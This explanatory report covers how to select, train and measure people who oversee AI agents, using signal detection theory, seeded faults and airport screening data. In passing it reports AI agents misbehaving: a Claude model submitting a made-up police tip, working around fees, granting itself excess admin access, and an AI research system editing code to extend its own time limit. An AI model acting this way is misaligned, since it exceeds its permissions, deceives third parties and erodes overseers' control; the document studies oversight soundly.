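# Selecting and training people to oversee autonomous AI systems

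## What overseers of AI agents do, and the older jobs that resemble theirs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human input between steps. People use agents to write software, analyse data and fill in forms. The overseer is the person who answers for the result, and who monitors the agent and corrects it, stops it or replaces its work when it goes wrong. Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a machine performs the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Operators of chemical plants and power stations work this way, and pilots have done so since autopilots took over cruise flight. Psychologists have studied for decades which people do such jobs well and whether an employer can identify them in advance. The same questions now arise for AI agents, but most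 studies of people supervising them date from 2025 and 2026.

A small lapse from the summer of 2026 illustrates the overseer's work. Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, and described a sighting it had made up. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached a homicide investigator, but the department still called the delay unacceptable. The model's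 instructions forbade it to sign in anywhere, open an account, give out personal data, buy anything or send something destructive, but left it free to submit ordinary forms.

Anthropic's own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also describes cases in which Claude worked around a token or a fee to reach data, and it judges the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal. That seems fair for a tip nobody read. The tip is still useful for studying oversight because there were several chances to catch it. A person could have closed the gap in the instructions, refused the submission just before it went out, stopped the run partway through, or found the tip in the records the next morning.

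### Four modes of oversight

Those chances correspond to four modes of work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes three of them: steering an agent before it runs, monitoring it in real time and auditing its work afterwards. The study includes approval prompts in monitoring, but it helps to treat approval as a fourth mode, because a person answering a prompt judges one action while the agent waits, whereas a person watching live has to follow a whole run as it happens.

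| Mode | What the overseer must notice | Time available | What an intervention consists of | Closest older job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command or submission that would do harm | As long as the person likes; in practice often seconds | Refusing the action | Baggage screener |
| Watching live | A run that is drifting from its goal or going round in circles | Until the agent takes a step that nobody can undo | Interrupting, redirecting or shutting down | Pilot monitoring an autopilot; plant operator |
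| Steering | A gap in the instructions, the permissions or the plan | Usually minutes or hours before the run | Rewriting the task, narrowing access, revising the plan | Air traffic controller; drone supervisor |
| Auditing finished work | A wrong result, or a right one reached by a wrong method | Until someone relies on the work | Rejecting, correcting, rerunning or rolling back | Quality inspector |

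Approval is the mode with the most data, nearly all from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Until recently, Claude Code by default asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like baggage screeners, these users make quick decisions about a long series of items, nearly all of them harmless.

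A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. A trial in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because the code was not their own, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with the automated check. Even so, the testers approved roughly six in seven of the dangerous commands, and the setting probably doesn't explain all of those approvals. The likely cause is automation complacency, the research term for monitoring an automated system too little because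 it is usually right.

Baggage screeners look for a known list of objects, such as knives, that count as threats in anyone's bag. Overseers of AI agents have a different task, because whether a command is dangerous depends on where it runs and what the user wanted. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Granting a role is an everyday action, so to see the fault, an overseer has to remember the original request and compare the command with it.

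Human approval is also becoming rarer. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. These prompts come from runs that are already in some trouble, so they are probably harder to judge than the old ones. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

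Watching an agent live is closer to a pilot's job of monitoring an autopilot. In both jobs, the system is right nearly all the time, so the person has little to do but must understand the problem and act at once when something goes wrong. But cockpit designers settled long ago which quantities matter, and the pilot can compare the altitude on the display with the assigned one. An agent's overseer sees a stream of text and code and has to work out what to look at.

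For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to label when a walking fruit fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. The project's lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, starts with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step has gone wrong. This check takes only a moment, but it requires knowing how flies walk.

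It also has a blind spot, as Ryo himself pointed out. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting will shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error and the plot still looks right, but each label may now belong to the wrong moment. An autopilot failure can also be subtle, but an aircraft has a true altitude and usually a second instrument that measures it. An agent's faulty work tends to look plausible because it takes the same form as sound work.

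For long runs, the plant operator is the better comparison. Anthropic describes the self-driving company Nuro running research agents overnight and reviewing their finished code in the morning, and a control room at night has similar long stretches in which nothing needs doing. But a plant's alarms are set to fixed limits that the equipment can't change, whereas agents have tried to change theirs. When the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran over the time allowed. Passi and Singh recount that the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Fortune reports that Anthropic uses the word "persistence" for a similar habit in Claude, which works around obstacles instead of stopping. An overseer watching live therefore has to look for successes that came too easily as well as for errors.

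Speed is another difference. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. To catch them in time, a person reading along would have had to look at the right line at the right moment.

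When steering, the overseer works before the agent runs. Passi and Singh divide steering into configuration, which sets limits on what the agent may touch or spend, and guidance, which supplies context, revises the plan or breaks the task into smaller pieces. Similarly, a drone supervisor sets a route and the areas to avoid, and an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to a given altitude. The overseer has to anticipate failures, which is difficult to do completely. In the police tip case, the instructions listed five forbidden things but left out a sixth.

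Controllers use a fixed vocabulary and a small set of manoeuvres, and pilots read their instructions back. Prompt writers have none of these aids and work in ordinary language. The laboratory team argued at length over how much detail to put in a prompt. A sparse prompt left the agent to supply the method and exposed its wrong assumptions. A full prompt spelled out the steps, file conventions and helper functions, and the project's supervisor worried that it might "smuggle a solution" to the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt and used more computation with the full one. Giving away the solution is cheating only in a benchmark, but any overseer who writes out every detail has already done much of the job.

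The closest thing agents offer to a read-back is a plan that the user can inspect before work starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so people evidently engage more with a plan than with a single command. The rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch a real fault, because they may also reject a sound plan when they prefer a different approach.

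Auditing is the mode that looks most like an older job, that of the inspector who checks a part with a gauge and a drawing. The fruit-fly laboratory shows the limits of that comparison. An agent there had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct procedure is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they went through its steps, they found that it had used one fly with a great many labels to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. An inspector who checked only the final figures would have passed the work, but there is no reason to expect the same method to give accurate figures for another set of flies.

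Reading the procedure is slow, however. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, leaving a raw log of 7,230 words. Overseers cannot rely on an agent's own explanation instead, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Overseers under that load may be tempted to accept the agent's account without checking it. Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of checking it against other evidence. It overlaps with complacency, in which an auditor never opens the log, but it can also affect an auditor who opens the log, sees a figure that contradicts the agent's summary, and accepts the summary anyway. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) comes close to measuring automation bias. The researchers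 had 50 professional analysts carry out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code and randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. Such judgment calls often have more than one reasonable answer, so agreeing was not necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that an agent's preference can determine a decision that is nominally the expert's.

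### What good oversight requires

Passi and Singh draw four components of effective oversight from this fieldwork. The overseer needs adequate *knowledge* of what the system can do and how it fails, sufficient *observation* of its actions, meaningful *control* over its behaviour, and *timely intervention* when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into buttons and prompts and much less into helping users understand the system and see what it was doing. The overseer may then take the blame for failures they had no real means of preventing.

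Most of this describes the job and its tools more than the person doing it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, come nearer to the person. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It treats monitoring as the detection of signals: the relevant cues have to be available, the overseer has to notice them, and the overseer has to interpret them correctly. For intervention the authors ask whether a suitable action is feasible at all, and whether the overseer is capable of taking it. They list five things that make up this capability:

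- authority, meaning the permission and access needed to act;
- skill, including knowledge of the field in which the agent works;
- willingness, which depends on the person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility;
- situation awareness, a correct understanding of what is going on;
- coordination with others who share the oversight.

An employer cannot select for all five. The organisation grants authority, and a high test score cannot make up for the lack of it. Coordination depends on colleagues and on how the organisation divides the work. Applying the framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers revealed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. Willingness depends partly on the person and partly on the workplace. Some people are surely readier than others to stop a machine that is probably right, but Gaube and colleagues also point to productivity targets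 that reward rapid acceptance of AI output, which could wear down almost anyone. Stable, measurable differences between people are therefore most likely in skill, situation awareness, and the noticing and interpreting of cues.

All of this is still informed guesswork about who will do well. The framework comes from expert discussion and worked examples, and the Data & Society vignettes come from a single laboratory that was benchmarking agents. Neither was designed to compare good overseers with poor ones.

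### What experienced users do differently

People who have overseen agents for a long time might show what skilled oversight involves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises data Anthropic published in February 2026 on how Claude Code users change with experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between a user's messages.

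Experienced users trust the agent more but also stop it more often. Anthropic sensibly interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the next prompt. Once they switch the prompts off, interrupting is the main control they have left during a run. They have moved from the first mode in the table to the second, and their interruption rate would rise even if they had become no better at spotting faults.

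The rise in automatic approval should also be discounted somewhat, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time and some new users may not have found the setting yet. People who reach 750 sessions are unlikely to be representative of everyone who started. Neither figure measures whether an interruption was warranted or how many faults passed without one. The figures therefore can't show whether experienced users are better at catching an agent's mistakes, although such users may well be better.

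Settling the question takes two separate measurements, which personnel psychologists call the predictor and the criterion. A predictor is anything measured before hiring or assignment that an employer uses to forecast later performance, such as a test score or, here, the number of sessions a person has spent with an agent. The criterion is the measure of that later performance. Validity is how well the predictor forecasts the criterion, usually given as a correlation, where 0 means the predictor doesn't help and 1 means it forecasts perfectly.

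The criterion is the harder of the two to find for overseers of AI agents. Interruptions are easy to count, but counting them would give a high score to a nervous overseer who stops every run and zero to one who steers so well that nothing needs stopping. Approval rates have the same defect, because the right rate depends on how many of the actions were dangerous. A fair score has to count the faults a person missed as well as those they caught. Nobody has a full list of the misses in ordinary work, so researchers plant faults of their own.

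## Measuring how well a person oversees

A seeded fault is an error that someone deliberately places in a system's output to see whether the overseer catches it. The tester knows where every fault is, so can count the misses. Planting faults takes work, and an employer may wonder whether its existing records would do instead. The choice matters because an employer can judge a hiring test only by how well it predicts the criterion, the measure of job performance the employer has chosen. If the criterion is mostly chance, an excellent test will look useless. If it measures the wrong thing, the employer will learn to hire for the wrong thing. For example, a firm that scored overseers by how many logs they opened would favor tests that select people who open many logs, whether or not those people catch errors.

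### Why ordinary records fall short

A clean safety record is the weakest of the usual criteria when faults are rare. Suppose an overseer handles 1,000 outputs in a quarter, five of them are faulty, and one in twenty missed faults causes harm that anyone notices. The chance of finishing the quarter without noticed harm is then 95% for an overseer who catches 80% of faults, 90% for one who catches 60%, and 77% for one who approves everything unread. Harm can also surface late, as with the false police tip.

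Supervisors who rate their staff have no list of the faults their staff have missed, and some of those faults may never come to light. Supervisors do notice speed, tidy notes and a false alarm that took up the team's afternoon, so their ratings probably favour people who seldom raise an alarm.

Activity logs record effort rather than its result, although they look more objective. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people working with AI agents, found that participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some produced useful evidence but misread it, and a log would have shown all of these participants checking the work.

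Accuracy alone is a poor measure of oversight when faulty outputs are rare. If one output in 200 is faulty, a person who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time. A useful score has to measure performance on faulty and sound outputs separately.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory provides a way to measure how well a person oversees an AI system. Psychologists have used it since the 1960s to study radar operators and others who watch for rare signals, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. An overseer's response to an output has four possible outcomes. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the person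 flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs flagged.

The theory assumes that every output raises some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound outputs and another, centered higher, for faulty ones. The curves overlap because some sound work looks odd and some faulty work looks fine. The overseer flags any output that raises suspicion above a certain level.

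Two numbers describe the person. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and it reflects how well the person tells faulty from sound output. The decision threshold, written c, is how much evidence the person requires before raising an alarm. It is zero midway between the curves and positive for someone who is slow to flag. The formulas are:

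d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

Two hypothetical overseers each review 250 outputs, 50 of them with seeded faults. Overseer A catches 40 of the faults and flags 20 of the 200 sound outputs, so A's d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c is −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. Overseer B catches fewer faults but raises far fewer false alarms. The lower rows of the table apply both overseers' rates to 10,000 outputs from ordinary work, in which one in 200 is faulty.

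| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults caught, of 50 | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 200 | 20 (10%) | 4 (2%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| Decision threshold, c | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| At work: faults caught, of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| At work: false alarms, of 9,950 sound outputs | 995 | 199 |
| At work: share of alarms that are real | 4% | 13% |

B has slightly higher sensitivity, but A catches more faults because A flags on weaker evidence. At work, A catches ten more faults than B and raises 796 more false alarms, or about 80 for each additional fault. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, catching each additional fault takes more than six and a half hours of checking. That time is well spent if the agent can delete a customer database, but not if it drafts meeting notes. An employer should prefer A if a missed fault does more harm than about 80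 false alarms, and B if it does less. B also has an advantage if someone else must act on the alarms, since a colleague who finds that 24 of every 25 are false may stop reading them.

Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review of research on long watches, gives the theory's formula for the best threshold. It uses β, the number of times likelier the evidence must be under a fault than under sound output before an alarm is worthwhile:

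β = (share of sound outputs ÷ share of faulty outputs) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

At one fault in 200, the first term is 199. An overseer who considered misses and false alarms equally bad, and gave no extra credit for right answers, should therefore flag a fault only if the evidence favoured one by 199 to 1, and would miss nearly every fault. A's actual threshold corresponds to a β of about 1.6, which is ideal if a miss is about 125 times as bad as a false alarm. B's β is about 8, which is ideal if a miss is about 25 times as bad. An employer who works out how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can tell overseers how cautious to be. If B flagged as freely as A and B's sensitivity stayed the same, B would catch about 85% of the faults.

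Measuring only overall accuracy can hide a change in threshold, because two groups with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with AI tools that made no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ reliably between the groups, but people who received recommendations had a lower threshold, meaning they required less evidence to say a theme was present. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. Participants were looking for themes rather than AI errors, so the threshold may not shift in the same direction when people oversee AI.

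Gawron reports two objections that the psychologist Donald Broadbent raised to the theory's assumptions. The two curves may not be normal or equally wide, and people may not be able to rank all their evidence on a single scale. Airport data give some support to the first objection. Hofer and Schwaninger found that X-ray screeners' results departed systematically from the pattern the theory predicts, and they recommended reporting a second measure, A′, alongside d′. When the assumptions fail, d′ can change just because a person becomes more cautious. Testers can check for this by asking overseers to rate their suspicion on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Their ratings show how hits and false alarms trade off at several thresholds.

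### How many seeded faults a fair score needs

A person who would catch half of all faults in the long run may catch seven out of ten on a lucky day. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and the rest is luck. Suppose overseers catch half the faults on average and their true hit rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance of their true hit rates is then 0.0225, and luck adds a variance of about 0.2275 divided by the number of faults in the test.

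With ten faults, the reliability is 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.02275), or about 0.50, so about half of the variation between scores is luck. Under the same assumptions, reliability rises to about 0.83 with 50 faults, and a tester needs 24 faults to reach 0.70 and 91 to reach 0.90. An unreliable criterion also makes every predictor look weaker than it is, although statisticians can partly correct for that.

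How reliable a score must be depends on its use. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) cites the usual guidance that reliability should be 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for a person, such as not getting hired. By this standard, Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, described earlier, gives a good estimate for the group but almost no information about any one tester, because each saw only one dangerous command.

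Even A and B, with 50 faults each, are hard to rank by sensitivity. Their d′ values differ by 0.18, but the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is about 0.36, so B may not be more sensitive than A. The difference between their thresholds is 0.68, nearly four times its own standard error, so the test establishes that B is less ready to raise an alarm.

Collecting 50 faults at their natural rate of one in 200 would take 10,000 outputs. Testers therefore make faults more common in tests than at work, as in the example above, where one output in five was faulty. This saves time but changes how people respond.

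### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment that established it, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, American airport security officers, and drivers looking out for road hazards.

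Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, the decision threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower, but some shift appears across very different tasks.

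The d′ from a seeded-fault test is therefore likely to carry over to ordinary work better than the hit rate does. Suppose A's threshold rose from 0.22 in the test to 1.2 at work while sensitivity stayed the same. A's hit rate would drop from 80% to about 44%, and the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1%. An employer who had promised clients that A catches four faults in five would be badly wrong.

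Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. This is probably because nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Summaries given after a block of trials had no detectable effect, but all of that evidence came from one publication. To measure how overseers behave at work, a test should therefore give them the same feedback they get there, which for most users of AI agents is little or none.

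Nobody has found an easy remedy. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback into long stretches of rare targets without feedback increased detection. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it lowered searchers' threshold for reporting a target without changing their sensitivity.

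### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports have the longest experience of planting faults in live work. Their method, threat image projection, inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. Typically, 1% to 4% of bags receive one. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was inserted. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it, in case it hid a real threat. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

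Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Reliability grew with the number of images, much as the standard formula predicts. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth. Reaching 0.9 in the eighth half-year would have required 728 images per screener, more than any screener saw in that period.

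The images no longer distinguished between screeners, because most screeners scored near the top of the scale once the average hit rate rose above 90%. They may have improved, or they may have come to recognise images that the airport had used for years. The same would happen with seeded faults in an agent's work. In the earlier calculation, 50 faults gave a reliability of 0.83, but they give 0.59 if the average hit rate is 0.9 and the true spread is only 0.05. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images as the average approaches 90%.

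The scores also predicted, to some extent, how well screeners detected real items. The airport regularly ran covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through security, and the researchers compared the results of nearly 1,200 of these tests with the screeners' scores on fictional threats. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, after adjusting for the type of item, the difficulty of the test and the checkpoint. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the fictional ones. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, which may have made those images easier to spot. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real bombs they would find.

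The biggest gap in these data is the false-alarm rate. The airport's system counted how often screeners rejected ordinary bags, but many of the rejected bags held an oversized bottle of liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out, so the rejections were correct. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′, and a high scorer may just reject a lot of bags. Some systems for checked luggage avoid the problem by showing whole prerecorded bags, including bags known to be harmless. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger found reliable scores with whole-bag images of checked luggage but not with threats projected into cabin bags, although high hit rates on the cabin bags may also explain the difference.

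### Recorded runs of AI agents

Recorded runs of AI agents can serve the same purpose as whole prerecorded bags. Testers can pick tasks with known answers, keep both failed and successful runs, and ask overseers to tell them apart. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) did this in the second and third of three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web for its user and displays each step. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

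In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed.

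The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between designs, which may account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which suggests that the flowchart did badly because it showed a sensible plan and hid the step that went wrong.

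For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using each interface for four. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface.

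Separating hits from false alarms makes the result less encouraging. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the old interface and the same number with the new one. Accuracy rose only because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

These results also show that a few answers can change d′ substantially in a small test. A false-alarm rate of zero has no finite z value, so Caruso and colleagues use a common fix. They replace zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of sound outputs, which gives 1/48 for the 24 correct answers here. The group's d′ then rises from about 1.5 with the old interface to 2.1 with the new one, and two answers account for the entire rise. A test therefore needs many sound outputs as well as many faults. This study also could not have ranked its participants, because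 each saw only four wrong answers, which gives a reliability of about 0.28 on the assumptions used earlier.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a fault. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that an overseer can detect unfair decisions only against a chosen standard of fairness. Everyday tasks need a standard too. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. In a different task, one of them saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. Testers should state the standard in the instructions and drop items on which experts disagree, or they will record a difference in preference as a missed fault.

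### Measuring the intervention itself

People who notice a fault may still fail to correct it. None of the three participants who noticed the estimated youth price arrived at the correct answer. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of an expert seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring whether overseers detect faulty outputs, whether they override them, whether they follow the agreed procedure, and what the long-term outcomes are. No study has yet established standard scores for interventions in the work of AI agents, but the older measures can be adapted.

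The obvious measure for someone watching an agent live is how long they take to stop it when something goes wrong. The clock should start when the first sign of the fault appears on the screen, since nobody can respond to it before then. How fast is fast enough depends on what the agent does next. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human check is not a meaningful control if the person arrives after the change that matters. Stopping an agent in 40 seconds saves files it would have deleted after a minute, but not files it deleted after ten seconds. The share of faults stopped before the first irreversible step is therefore more informative than an average time. An average also leaves out faults the person never stopped, so an overseer who catches only glaring errors can look quicker than one who also catches subtle ones.

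The overseer's choice of action needs its own score. Gaube and colleagues list correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision among the possible interventions. When Claude chose full administrative control for a request that called for read-only access to billing, the right response was to refuse that role and ask for a narrower one. Approving the role would have missed the fault, and shutting down the whole run would also have been a poor choice. Experts can rank the possible responses to each seeded fault before the test, and scores can reflect that ranking. The tester should first confirm that the right response is possible. Two participants in the aquarium task asked the agent to look up prices for Washington residents, and it never fully managed to do so, which was not the participants' fault. To measure steering, the tester can leave a gap in the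 instructions and record whether the overseer fills it before the run begins.

In live monitoring, a false alarm is a needless interruption. The formulas for d′ and c apply directly to approval prompts and finished reports, because each is a separate item that the overseer either flags or passes, but a continuous run has no such items. The tester can cut recorded runs into segments of a few minutes and count the sound segments that the overseer interrupted, or report needless interruptions per hour of sound work. The record should also include how much damage each needless interruption did, because a ten-second pause to ask the agent a question does much less damage than killing an overnight run that was going well.

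## Reading a validity figure

Once an employer has a fair score for each overseer, it can check how well a test given before hiring predicted those scores. The result is a correlation, r, which usually looks small. A test with a correlation of .40 is useful, even though it accounts for only 16% of the variation in performance (.40 squared). It is more informative to estimate how much better the employer's hires will perform than people picked at random.

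### From a correlation to better hires

Suppose test scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires the top 20% of applicants. On average, those people score 1.40 standard deviations above the applicant mean. If performance rises in a straight line with the test score, their expected performance, in standard deviations above the applicant average, is:

expected gain = r × 1.40

The gain is 0.28 at r = .20 and 0.56 at r = .40. A perfect test would give a gain of 1.40, so r is also the share of the maximum gain that a test delivers.

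In the earlier example, overseers caught half of all faults on average, and their true hit rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A test with a validity of .20 would raise the average hit rate of new hires to about 54%, and one with a validity of .40 would raise it to about 58%. Out of 1,000 faults, an overseer hired using the better test would catch about 84 more on average than one hired at random.

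Forecasts about one person are much weaker. Of two randomly chosen applicants, the one with the higher score will perform better 56% of the time at r = .20 and 63% of the time at r = .40.

The gain also depends on how selective the employer can be. The multiplier falls from 1.40 to 0.80 for an employer that hires the top half, and to 0.35 for one that has to take eight applicants in ten. It shrinks further if the best applicants turn the job down.

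### Two corrections

The observed validity is the correlation researchers calculate from their data. It tends to be too low, because luck affects measured job performance and nobody can measure the performance of people who weren't hired. Personnel psychologists therefore try to estimate how well the test would predict an error-free measure of performance among all applicants. They don't correct for errors in the test itself, because employers have to hire on the scores they actually get.

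The correction for an unreliable criterion is:

corrected r = r ÷ √(reliability of the criterion)

A test that correlates .40 with overseers' true hit rates would correlate about .28 with their scores on the ten-fault test described earlier, which had a reliability of .50. With 50 faults and a reliability of .83, the correlation would be about .36. Dividing each of these lower correlations by the square root of the matching reliability recovers the .40.

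Most validity studies use supervisors' ratings as the criterion. The reliability of these ratings is how closely two supervisors agree about the same worker, and researchers usually put it at .52 or .60. Correcting a validity figure for unreliability raises it by 39% if the reliability is .52 and by 29% if it is .60.

The other correction is for range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation that occurs when researchers study only people who already passed a selection. If an employer hired only high scorers, its staff differ little on the test, and everything else that affects their work drowns out those small differences. The standard formula is:

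corrected r = r·u ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here u is the standard deviation of test scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. Many papers report the inverse, so a u of 1.5 appears as .67.

Suppose a study finds a validity of .23, the reliability of the ratings is .60, and u is 1.5. The reliability correction comes first:

.23 ÷ √.60 = .297, or about .30

(.297 × 1.5) ÷ √(1 + .297² × 1.25) = .42

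The expected gain from hiring the top 20% rises from 0.32 to 0.59 standard deviations without any new data, so the increase depends on the assumptions behind it. The range formula assumes that the same straight line relates scores to performance for low scorers whom nobody has seen at work, and that performance varies equally widely around the line at every score. It also assumes that the employer hired on this test alone and that the value of u is right.

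### How over-correction happens

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that employers rarely hire on one test alone. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among its staff falls to 60% of the applicants' spread, and u is 1.67. If it instead hires the top 30% on an interview that correlates .50 with the test, and gives its staff the test only later, the spread falls only to about 90%, and u is 1.11. Sackett and colleagues found no two different kinds of selection method that correlate much above .50, so they regard this second case as close to the worst realistic one. With a u of 1.11, the formula corrects the .297 in the example to about .33 instead of .42.

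Concurrent studies test existing staff, while predictive studies test applicants and follow them up. Concurrent studies are far more common, but they seldom record the spread of applicants' scores. Researchers who pool many studies in a meta-analysis have therefore often taken u from a few predictive studies and applied it to all the others. For example, one European meta-analysis of ability tests covered 120 studies but had values of u for only 20, averaging 1.61. The two corrections together raised the validity from .29 to .62, even though 78% of the studies had tested existing staff.

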